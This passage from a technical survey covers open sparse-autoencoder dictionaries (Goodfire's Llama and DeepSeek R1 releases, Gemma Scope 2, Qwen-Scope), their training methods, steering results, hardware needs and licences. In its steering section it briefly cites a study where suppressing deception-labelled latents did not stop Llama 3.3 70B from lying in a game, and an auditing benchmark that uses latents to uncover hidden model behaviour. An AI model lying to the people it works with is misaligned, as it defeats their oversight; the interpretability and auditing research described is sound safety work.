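Mixing chat data with web text gave a wider range of latents, but more of them were dead or very rarely active, and the live ones seemed less useful for steering. Goodfire guesses that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes useful for steering, and that a varied dataset of fixed size gives each latent too few examples to become useful for steering. Goodfire based these comparisons on qualitative impressions and published no scores.

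For the preview, Goodfire made the conservative choice of ReLU with an L1 penalty, following settings that Anthropic had published in April 2024. It avoided TopK and JumpReLU because dictionaries trained with them seemed to have some latents that were active extremely often. The released dictionaries also used the Anthropic settings as a starting point, according to the announcement.

### What Goodfire withheld

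Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features before the release. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that most of these relate to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which some of the LMSYS conversations contain. They did not think that publishing dictionaries for these models would meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the removed features.

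The percentages in the table include dead latents, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 30% was harmful content. For the 70B model, 3.5% is about 2,300 latents. The published file is as large as a full dictionary of 65,536, so Goodfire probably blanked their weights and kept their places in the numbering. A latent that never activates in this file may be one that Goodfire removed. That matters most to people studying how a model processes violent or criminal requests, because they would look for the removed latents.

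Goodfire also left the feature labels out of the download. The model cards direct users to Ember, Goodfire's product, for the labels, which gave researchers a reason to use it after the weights were free.

### Steering the Llama models

Goodfire steers by setting a latent to a chosen value. If h_i is the latent's current activation and h′ is the new one, the activation vector becomes

x_new = x + (h′ − h_i) · d_i

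where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. Everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in x, so its errors do not damage the model's output. Goodfire lets h′ go below zero, which the encoder itself could never produce, to block a behaviour more strongly than switching the latent off would.

McGrath and colleagues demonstrate this by asking Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing a latent for talking like a pirate. A few pirate words appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the whole style changed at about 0.5. At 0.6 the galaxy's size was wrong, but most facts were still correct. At 1 many were wrong, with distances in nautical units, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave the answer at 1.4 a high score. Goodfire's announcement uses a similar test, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as evidence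 that the released dictionaries steer well, so they could score well even if steering made the model less accurate.

In the September 2024 preview, some latents steered reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suggests that some features may be spread over several layers, so the layers after 19 would add a part that the steering does not change. Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than causing it, because several latents often responded to the same thing and blocking one left the others active. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that changing latents labelled as deception did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game. Either problem could explain this result, but the labels may also have been wrong.

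### DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire published two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its MLPs consist of many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the dictionaries as the first public ones for a true reasoning model and for any model of this size. EleutherAI and OpenMOSS had already published dictionaries for small models trained on R1's output, but not for R1 itself.

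Both R1 dictionaries are for layer 37 of 61. Goodfire trained the general one on R1's activations over its own published collection of reasoning text, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large set of worked mathematics problems. The card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, gives no width, L0 or token count, and its text does not mention a licence. The first upload of what the card calls the logic dictionary (presumably the general one) was faulty, so anyone who downloaded it before 17 April 2025 needs the corrected file.

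Goodfire reports latents for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, when the model abandons one approach and tries another. The examples are hand-picked, and the passages that activate a latent most strongly don't fully establish what it represents. A latent that is active whenever R1 backtracks might only be detecting the word "Wait", which often begins such passages. An easy test would be to insert "Wait" into text that contains no reasoning.

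Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that the model treats this stock opening as part of the prompt. The activations provide some independent support for this, since the tokens with extremely large activations, which are normally at the very start of a response, were near the end of the opening phrase in R1.

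R1 also responded differently to strong steering. Steering a latent too strongly usually makes a model keep returning to the latent's topic until its output becomes incoherent. With some latents in R1, increasing the strength instead brought back the original behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire gives two demonstrations, and in both, steering worked only within a limited range of strengths. One uses a latent for division (number 22,286) to change the operation in "What is 1024 times 2?", and the other uses a latent labelled "Answer Quickly" (15,072) to shorten R1's thinking about the meaning of life.

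Goodfire's working explanation is that reasoning training rewards a model for detecting when its own processing has gone wrong, so a large disturbance triggers a correction. Goodfire had not studied the effect systematically. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, also sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the question while the steering continues, at a rate of 3.8%. A model can therefore have some ability to recover without reasoning training. But restarting halfway through an answer is different from reverting at high steering strengths, so Goodfire's explanation could still be right about R1.

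### Collecting activations from a model this large

Goodfire says only that it used its own inference engine for R1. It explained its methods in more detail in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026), which is about Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer. At 100 tokens per second, which it gives as a naive speed, this would take about a year. The main saving came from having all the text ready beforehand and running the model over it only to record activations. This is faster because a language model generates text one token at a time but can process existing text many tokens at once.

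Goodfire added the recording step to SGLang, open-source software for running large models quickly. SGLang gains much of its speed by batching tokens from unrelated texts and cutting long texts into chunks, so Goodfire had to tag every vector with its source text and position. The model also ran across eight GPUs, each of which computed only part of a layer's output. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs combined their parts, which gave it complete vectors without extra work. Writing to disk is much slower than running the model, so the software first copied each batch to a spare area of GPU memory. Separate processes then moved the batch to main memory and on to disk while the model continued.

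One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, and ten machines finished in about six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Google stored about 600 times as much for Gemma Scope because it covered so many layers and sites, even though its largest model had only 27 billion parameters.

### One layer of a large model or every layer of a small one

Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50. A user can see which latents are active there, which texts activate them, and how changing one affects the answer. Gradients can also be used to estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular output token, and Goodfire used them in its interface to suggest latents worth steering. But the user cannot see which latents in earlier layers produced the active ones, or which latents in later layers they affect. Tracing a circuit requires dictionaries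 for the other layers it passes through, preferably transcoders.

This is enough for monitoring and for many experiments on behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an auditing agent the latents active at layer 50 as clues to what a model is hiding. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) searches Goodfire's Llama dictionaries for latents related to reasoning and steers them, also at layer 50.

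*Llama Scope*, by contrast, has dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher can use it to find the layer where a concept first appears, or to follow an addition from the digits to the answer. But its dictionaries were trained on a base model, and an 8B model cannot do some of what a 70B chat model or R1 does. If the small model never backtracks, for example, its dictionaries can't show what makes R1 backtrack.

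Even for work at one layer, the choice of layer and width is a compromise between steering and classification. McGrath and colleagues found that steering works best with narrow, sparse dictionaries near the middle of the model, while they expect classification to benefit from wider ones near the start or the end. Goodfire's choices favour steering, so someone who wants to detect a rare topic reliably may do better with a wider dictionary, even one for a smaller model.

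Training dictionaries for all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B would have taken about seven times as much compute as training one. Running the model up to layer 50 takes about 87 billion operations per token, and training Goodfire's dictionary on the result takes about 6.4 billion. All 80 dictionaries could share one full run of the model, so training them would take about 650 billion operations per token in total. They would take up 344 GB. Goodfire does not explain why it stopped at one layer, but dictionaries for the other layers would have been of little use in a steering product.

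Llama 3.1 8B is the best model for comparing the two approaches, since it has both Goodfire's chat dictionary at layer 19 and OpenMOSS's base dictionaries at every layer. A researcher could find a latent in Goodfire's dictionary, look for a similar direction in OpenMOSS's dictionary at the same layer, and then trace that direction through the model. The match might fail because the dictionaries differ in training text and method, as well as in whether they were trained on the chat or base model.

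### Hardware

The dictionaries are small enough for an ordinary computer, and Goodfire's sample code loads an R1 dictionary on a CPU. The models are much harder to run. Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 141 GB at 16-bit precision, so it just fits on two 80 GB data-centre GPUs with the 4.3 GB dictionary. A user who only wants to read latents can drop the layers after 50, but the rest still needs about 90 GB. Compressing the model to 4 bits reduces it to roughly 40 GB, which can fit on a single large GPU, but may shift the activations away from those the dictionary was trained on.

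R1 is far harder to run. Each token uses only about 37 billion of its parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so all 671 billion have to be in memory. At the 8-bit precision in which DeepSeek released them, they don't fit in the 640 GB of a standard machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. A user needs two such machines or one with newer GPUs that have more memory. For users without this hardware, Goodfire published databases of the passages that activate each latent most strongly. With these, they can browse the dictionary, but they can't test it on new text or steer the model.

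Neuronpedia has made the 70B dictionary easier to use since late 2025. In its *Fall Update*, it announced pages and automatic labels for the dictionary's latents, and an API that runs the model on a user's own prompts, up to four at a time with at most 256 tokens each. It added steering on 22 November.

### The end of the hosted interface

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 post that its demo interface and API "have been deprecated". The API is presumably Ember, which the model cards still cite as the source of labels. Researchers can use Neuronpedia's labels instead, and some have copies of Goodfire's labels. *AuditBench* used Goodfire's.

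Goodfire has published few dictionaries since R1, and most are not for language models. In May 2025 it released one for the image generator SDXL-Turbo, along with an app for editing pictures through latents, which it describes in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. In June it released one for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and in August it uploaded a layer-15 dictionary, made for a hackathon, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. In September 2026, Goodfire's Hugging Face page listed only these three and the Llama and R1 releases. Goodfire also trained a dictionary on Kimi K2 activations and used it to steer the model mid-reasoning, but the page did not list that dictionary.

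## Gemma Scope 2: chat models and computation across layers

Goodfire's dictionaries cover one layer of a chat model, while the first Gemma Scope covers every layer but mostly for base models. On 19 December 2025 Google announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the base and chat models in the Gemma 3 family, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also contains dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind distributes the weights in ten repositories, one for the base and one for the instruction-tuned version of each size, under the same CC-BY-4.0 licence as the first Gemma Scope.

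### Coverage and scale

| Where | Kind | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, three sites | SAE | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Every layer's MLP | Transcoder, with and without skip | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Four layers, three sites | SAE | 16K, 64K, 256K; also 1M on the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Four layers' MLPs | Transcoder, with and without skip | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
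| Four layers together | Crosscoder | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| All layers together, 270M and 1B models only | Cross-layer transcoder, with and without skip | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

The four layers are at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. In the 62-layer 27B model, they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. At these layers, Google also trained copies of the dictionaries from different random seeds, using one combination of width and L0 for each kind of dictionary.

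The five model sizes have 188 layers in total. If Google filled every cell of the table, each layer has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders. The first two rows would then come to about 7,500 dictionaries for the ten models, compared with just over 2,000 in the entire first suite.

The folder names in the repositories are easy to mix up. `resid_post` has the residual-stream dictionaries for the four chosen layers, and `resid_post_all` has those for every layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses the suite to study the stability of sets of latents, notes that the medium-L0 dictionaries Google recommends exist only for a few layers. Following a feature through the whole model therefore means using an L0 of about 10 or about 100. The card for the 4B chat model also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, probably in text carried over from a template, although it lists them elsewhere as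 available only for the 270M and 1B models.

In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 involved training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. That is nearly five times the storage the first Gemma Scope needed. They believe Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

The technical paper gives no token counts or compute totals, but the token count can be roughly estimated from the storage figure. Saving one 32-bit vector for each site and each transcoder input, in every layer of the five base models, takes about 10 MB per token. At that rate, 110 petabytes would hold activations for about 11 billion tokens, within the 4 to 16 billion range Google used for the first suite.

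The parameter figure looks conservative. Based on the table, the every-layer dictionaries for the base models alone should have about 3.5 trillion parameters. The total is about 1.4 trillion if we count only one sparsity level and one of the two kinds of transcoder. Google counted the first suite's latents in a similar way.

Only a small part of Gemma Scope 2 can be browsed online. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million latents, while the first two rows of the table imply about a billion.

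### Controlling how often latents are active

In the first suite, Google set the strength λ of the sparsity penalty and found out after training what L0 it had produced. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose the L0 in advance and penalised departures from it:

penalty = λ · (2 / L0\*) · (L0 − L0\*)²

L0\* is the target number of active latents per token. If the target is 50, a token with 60 active latents incurs a penalty of 4λ and one with 100 incurs 100λ. The penalty also applies to tokens with too few active latents, so training pushes L0 towards the target from both sides. The team says the factor 2/L0\* makes the gradient roughly match that of the old penalty when L0 is twice the target. In the printed formula, however, the new gradient is four times the old one at that point, and the two are equal when L0 is 1.25 times the target. Someone reimplementing the method may therefore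 need a different λ.

A second penalty applies to latents that are active on a large share of tokens. These had been a problem in both OpenAI's suite and the first Gemma Scope, since many have no clear meaning. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, explained why an ordinary L0 penalty allows them. If p_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the average L0 is the sum of all the p_i. A latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to this sum, as much as 500 latents each active on one token in a thousand. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training keeps a very frequent latent if it reduces the reconstruction error.

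Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

penalty = λ · Σ_i (p_i + p_i² / p₀)

With p₀ set to 0.1, the extra term is 2.5 for the latent that is active half the time and 0.005 for the 500 rare ones combined. In a test on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the extra term nearly eliminated the frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same L0.

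For Gemma Scope 2, Google combined a penalty on frequent latents with the new target penalty. Under an aggressive setting, no latent in the residual-stream dictionaries was active on more than 10% of the roughly 51 million tokens measured.

It is less certain that this is an improvement. Smith and colleagues caution that some frequent latents might represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty might also split one meaningless frequent latent into several rarer meaningless ones, which would make the frequency chart look better without making the dictionary easier to interpret. When they weighted each latent by its frequency, their interpretability scores improved or stayed about the same, which is some evidence against such splitting. They had not tested the method on tasks such as steering.

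### Matryoshka training

Google also used a version of Matryoshka training. It addresses absorption, where a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, show absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new latent responded only to that name. A user relying on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as female.

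The sparsity penalty causes this. Representing "Lily" with both a female-word latent and a Lily latent takes two active latents. If the Lily latent's direction also includes the female part, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction.

Matryoshka training removes most of the benefit of this shortcut. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first m of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m:

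x̂_m = b_dec + Σ_{i ≤ m} f_i d_i

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Suppose the female-word latent is among the first 2,048 and the Lily latent comes much later. When the reconstruction uses only the first 2,048 latents, it excludes the Lily latent, so the error goes up unless the female-word latent is active on "Lily". With the female-word latent active, the Lily latent only has to add what is specific to the name.

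Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest being 2,048. They compared these nested dictionaries with BatchTopK dictionaries, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token.

| At an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
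| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The first two rows come from one narrow task, detecting the first letter of a word, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other features. However, the Matryoshka dictionaries also did better at removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing others, a test that covers a wider range of features. Training took about 50% longer.

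There is less direct evidence for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues found that latents with low index numbers are active much more often than later ones, although the order is not strict. Matryoshka training should produce this pattern, and users can treat a low number as a rough sign of a broader latent. But McDougall and colleagues did not measure absorption in the new dictionaries. Their announcement presents Matryoshka training as resolving certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope, while their technical paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

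The suite has no ordinary dictionaries to compare with the Matryoshka ones. A separate release, described in the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, includes Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Researchers can compare these with the first Gemma Scope, which covers the same models. Such comparisons would also have to cover problems that Matryoshka training was not designed to solve. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next.

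### Fine-tuning on the model's own replies

Google trained the first Gemma Scope suite's few chat dictionaries on web documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, it took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had each chat model write its own replies, and trained on the resulting activations. Goodfire also used LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the replies in that collection come from other chatbots.

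Google made each chat dictionary by fine-tuning a copy of the base model's dictionary on the chat model. Smith and colleagues had compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on chats, using the latents of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests. The two methods worked about equally well, and both beat the original chat dictionaries. They recommended fine-tuning because it takes less compute.

They also considered whether fine-tuning might miss features specific to chat because every latent was already in use. To test this, they reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning. The reset made no systematic difference to the detection of harmful requests, and automatic interpretability scores were better without it. The short fine-tuning run may not have given the reset latents enough time to learn much, so the test doesn't fully settle the question.

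A chat dictionary starts as a copy of the base one, so researchers can compare latents with the same number, find those that changed most, and ask what instruction tuning did to them. Matching latents may no longer have the same meaning, so it would be sensible to check that their decoder directions are still close before reusing a label from the base model.

Both prompt collections date from 2023 and consist of ordinary conversations. Google hopes the suite will help people audit and debug AI agents, but long agent transcripts with tool calls are probably rare in this training text, so the dictionaries may reconstruct them less accurately.

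Google fine-tuned a select few dictionaries in another way as well, to preserve the model's predictions and not only its activations:

loss = (MSE + α β KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. At every step, α rescales the KL term to the size of the MSE term, so a given β sets the same relative weight at every layer. The loss therefore always equals the MSE in value, but its gradient differs because training treats α as a constant.

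### Why cross-layer transcoders stop at 1B

The multi-layer dictionaries were the hardest part to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the output of that MLP and every later one, so it needs a separate decoder direction for each of those layers. With L layers, F latents per layer and activation vectors of length n, the number of weights is about

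F · n · L (encoder) + F · n · L(L + 1)/2 (decoder)

With 16,384 latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder has about 7 billion parameters for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. For the 27B model it has about 177 billion, compared with 11 billion for 62 separate transcoders of the same width. Storing the gradients and the optimiser's running averages during training would bring the total memory for the 27B model to about 2.8 TB at 32-bit precision. Computation also grows with the square of the number of layers if the decoder processes every latent.

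This is presumably why Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The crosscoders span four layers, which keeps them practical to train even for the 27B model.

Some other groups could train a cross-layer transcoder for a small model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library and reports using it to train one with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, though it used only 300 million tokens. Neuronpedia also announced open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

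McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation required in several ways. Well over 99% of latents are inactive on a typical token, but an ordinary decoder still multiplies all those zeros by their directions. The team instead used sparse kernels, low-level routines adapted from OpenAI's work, which fetch only the directions of the active latents and add them up. If the total number of active latents is fixed, the decoder's computation then grows only in proportion to the number of layers it writes to.

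These routines need to know the number of active latents in advance, which BatchTopK provides and JumpReLU doesn't. According to the paper's appendix, the team usually trained its multi-layer dictionaries and transcoders with BatchTopK, then converted them to JumpReLU by choosing suitable thresholds. But the same appendix introduces BatchTopK as an experiment, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes every dictionary as trained with the quadratic penalty. The published files all use JumpReLU, but it is unclear exactly how Google trained the multi-layer ones.

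The team divided the latents among many chips, as it had for the wider dictionaries of the first suite. In the BatchTopK version, each chip selects the strongest of its own latents rather than the strongest across all chips, which McDougall and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They shortened training further by building each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones. They took the first latents from each layer, because Matryoshka training tends to put the most important latents first. At first this produced many near-duplicates, because a feature that persists across layers has a latent in several of them. The team solved this by starting with the earliest layer and, for each latent chosen, excluding the later-layer latents that matched it best. They measured the match by the dot product of the early latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction,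 which indicates how strongly the later latent would respond to the early one's output.

Training lowered the combined dictionary's initially high L0 to the target over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation to those required in a multi-layer dictionary. It could also mean that training settled near wherever it started, which only a run from random weights could rule out.

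### Skip connections and smaller attribution graphs

Adding skip connections (direct linear paths) lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Google calls the skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends using them.

The team also compared attribution graphs, which show the latents that contributed to a prediction and the links between them. They ranked the latents by influence for the Gemma 3 1B chat model on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", then counted how many accounted for a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones, and adding skip connections reduced the number for both. McDougall and colleagues report that this holds generally and agrees with Anthropic's earlier results, but they published curves only for this prompt.

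Cross-layer transcoders produce smaller graphs, which are easier to read, partly because they can represent a feature present in ten layers with one latent instead of ten. But a graph can also be small because it omits something, such as the unlabelled computation in a skip connection.

Cross-layer transcoders have a related problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post by Lange and colleagues, who claim in its title that these transcoders are incentivised to learn unfaithful circuits. Suppose a model computes an intermediate fact in layer 5 and uses it in layer 15. A faithful account needs an active latent for each step. A cross-layer latent in layer 5 could instead write the final result directly to layer 15, which uses one fewer active latent but hides the second step. The graph would be smaller and the prediction just as good, so counting latents can't show which kind of transcoder describes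 the model better. A better test would be to change the intermediate fact inside the model and check whether the graph predicts the effect.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", uses Gemma Scope 2's ordinary transcoders for the base models from 1B to 27B. If the subtitle is right, many latents correspond to single neurons that a researcher could read from the MLP without training anything.

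For the three larger models, single-layer transcoders are the suite's only option for tracing a circuit through every layer. The documentation of the circuit-tracer library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes an example that converts a set for the 27B base model, with 262,144 latents per layer, and saves the result to the user's disk. With skip connections, a set of that width takes up about 350 GB at 16-bit precision, several times the size of the model. The library can load the encoders and decoders lazily, presumably so that users don't need to keep the whole set in memory. The set with 16K latents per layer takes up about 25 GB, and Google suggests that width when circuit analysis becomes too demanding.

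## Qwen-Scope and other dictionaries for recent open models

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes TopK dictionaries for the residual stream of every layer in seven models. The models cover two different designs, whereas Google built Gemma Scope 2 for one model family. Qwen-Scope has only single-layer dictionaries, while Gemma Scope 2 also includes some that span several layers. Most of the Qwen-Scope paper is about using the dictionaries to build better models.

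### Coverage and terms

| Model | Design | Layers | Activation vector | Dictionaries per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32K latents, K = 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Dense | 36 | 4,096 | 64K latents, K = 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32K latents, K = 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Dense | 32 | 4,096 | 64K latents, K = 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, instruction-tuned | Dense | 64 | 5,120 | 80K latents, K = 50 and 100 |
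| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 48 | 2,048 | 32K with K = 50; 128K with K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 40 | 2,048 | 32K with K = 50; 128K with K = 100 |

The team counts these as 14 groups, two for each model, with 544 dictionaries and about 37 million latents in total. All the dictionaries are for base models except those for the 27B model. The suite has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs, so it is better suited to monitoring and steering than to tracing circuits.

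Qwen released the 27B and 35B-A3B models on 24 February 2026, so their dictionaries followed within about three months. The suite leaves out two larger Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters.

Deng and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text from Qwen's pretraining data, which outsiders cannot get. They used OpenAI's auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents, and report a negligible number of them in almost all the dictionaries. But they give no token count, compute figure, FVU or delta loss, so anyone relying on a particular layer would first need to measure its reconstruction error.

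The team also dropped activation vectors with extremely large norms, which in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B occur mostly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measures six of the Qwen3 8B dictionaries, notes that the team does not specify the cutoff. It is therefore safest to ignore latent activations on the first token.

Qwen writes in the model card for the wide Qwen3 30B-A3B dictionaries that using base-model dictionaries on post-trained versions is reasonable in most situations. Google's tests on Gemma 2 mostly support this, but Deng and colleagues report no such test for Qwen. The card numbers layers from 0 and their paper numbers them from 1, so "layer 30" in the paper may be `layer29.sae.pt` in the download.

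The licence is more restrictive than those of most other suites. The card lists it as "other", with the name "qwen", whereas Qwen distributes the Qwen3.5 35B-A3B base model under Apache 2.0. A caution on the card, which the paper repeats, prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to produce harmful content, which it defines partly by "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project owner reserves the right of final interpretation.

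These terms are in tension with the paper, which encourages developers to use the dictionaries in practical work. A company that suppressed a latent in a commercial chatbot might violate them, and a safety researcher who steered a model into writing harmful text to test a filter might too.

### What a mixture-of-experts model changes

A dense model has one MLP per layer, while a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1 has many small ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

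A mixture-of-experts layer combines the chosen experts' outputs into one vector of the usual length and adds it to the residual stream. A residual-stream dictionary can therefore keep the same design, and Goodfire had already trained two for R1. But the dictionary cannot show which experts wrote a feature into the stream, so a user who wants to know that must also record the router's choices. A transcoder would be harder to train, because it would have to imitate a computation that changes abruptly whenever the router picks different experts.

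A model may also have more features relative to the size of its vector. Qwen3 30B-A3B's vector has 2,048 entries, the same as the 1.7B model's, but its experts can store much more knowledge, so it probably packs more features into the same space. Deng and colleagues trained the 128K dictionaries to capture finer-grained structure, with 64 latents per entry of the vector instead of 16. They don't report whether this worked. This is hard to check with these files because the wide dictionaries also have twice as many active latents, so any difference could come from either change.

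Memory is also a practical problem. As with R1, users have to load all the experts, and the 48 wide dictionaries for Qwen3 30B-A3B add another 26 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model has.

### Steering, comparing benchmarks and detecting toxic text

Deng and colleagues tested the dictionaries in several uses, but compared them with other methods only in uses that change how a model is trained. The three uses described here don't change the model's weights, and none was compared with a simpler method.

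To steer a model, the team picks a latent by comparing average activations on texts with and without some property, or by searching automatic labels. The evidence is two examples with Qwen3 models. In one, the model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activation on that answer, found one for Chinese (number 6,159), and removed the Chinese text by suppressing that latent. In the other, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese (36,398) changed the style of a story. The team doesn't report a success rate over many prompts for either example, or compare steering with the simpler method of asking for English or classical Chinese.

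The benchmark analysis is meant to save the compute of testing many models on many sets of questions. Deng and colleagues record which latents are active on the last token of each question, and treat the combined set as a fingerprint of what the benchmark tests. They then calculate

redundancy = average coverage × N / F

where N is the number of questions and F is the number of different latents that the whole benchmark activates. Average coverage is the share of those F latents that a random sample of questions activates, averaged over all sample sizes. A benchmark scores high if a few questions already activate most of its latents, and if it activates few latents for its size.

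As a check, they measured how well random samples of questions preserved the ranking of 26 pretrained checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Benchmark size could explain part of this correlation. Average coverage can only vary between about 0.5 and 1, so most of the variation probably comes from N / F. The ranking measure should also rise with N, since a tenth of a large benchmark gives a steadier ranking than a tenth of a small one. Deng and colleagues do give exceptions, such as GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions but scores as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000. They do not report how well the number of questions alone would predict redundancy.

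Deng and colleagues also use the fingerprints to compare benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K's school-level problems activate, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores. The correlation rose to 0.76 after they adjusted for general ability using scores on the knowledge test MMLU. They suggest that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K. This seems too confident, since MATH misses over a third of GSM8K's latents and they don't report testing how dropping GSM8K affects the rankings.

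For toxic text, the team used a public collection in 13 languages, with about 4,000 examples per language for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic. Each latent gets the score

Δ = share of toxic texts where it is active − share of clean texts where it is active

The classifier takes the few latents with the highest Δ in a layer and flags a text as toxic if any of them is active on any token. The test measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. For English, the best layer scored above 0.90 in both Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Flagging every text would score 0.67. Latents chosen on English also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

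A tenth of the labelled data was enough for about 99% of the performance. But an ordinary linear classifier could use the same labels on the raw activations without a dictionary, so the result does not show that the dictionary improved accuracy. The dictionary's advantage is that a user can trace each decision to a latent and a token. The 0.90 is slightly inflated because the team picked the best layer using the test data, although choosing the layer with the highest Δ usually did nearly as well.

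### Using latents in training

Multilingual models occasionally switch into a language the user didn't ask for. Deng and colleagues found that the encoder's value for a Chinese latent rises over the tokens before such a switch. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made Chinese text less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect. This is better evidence than the steering example because it includes a control.

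They then added a term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ ReLU(f_s(x) − α)

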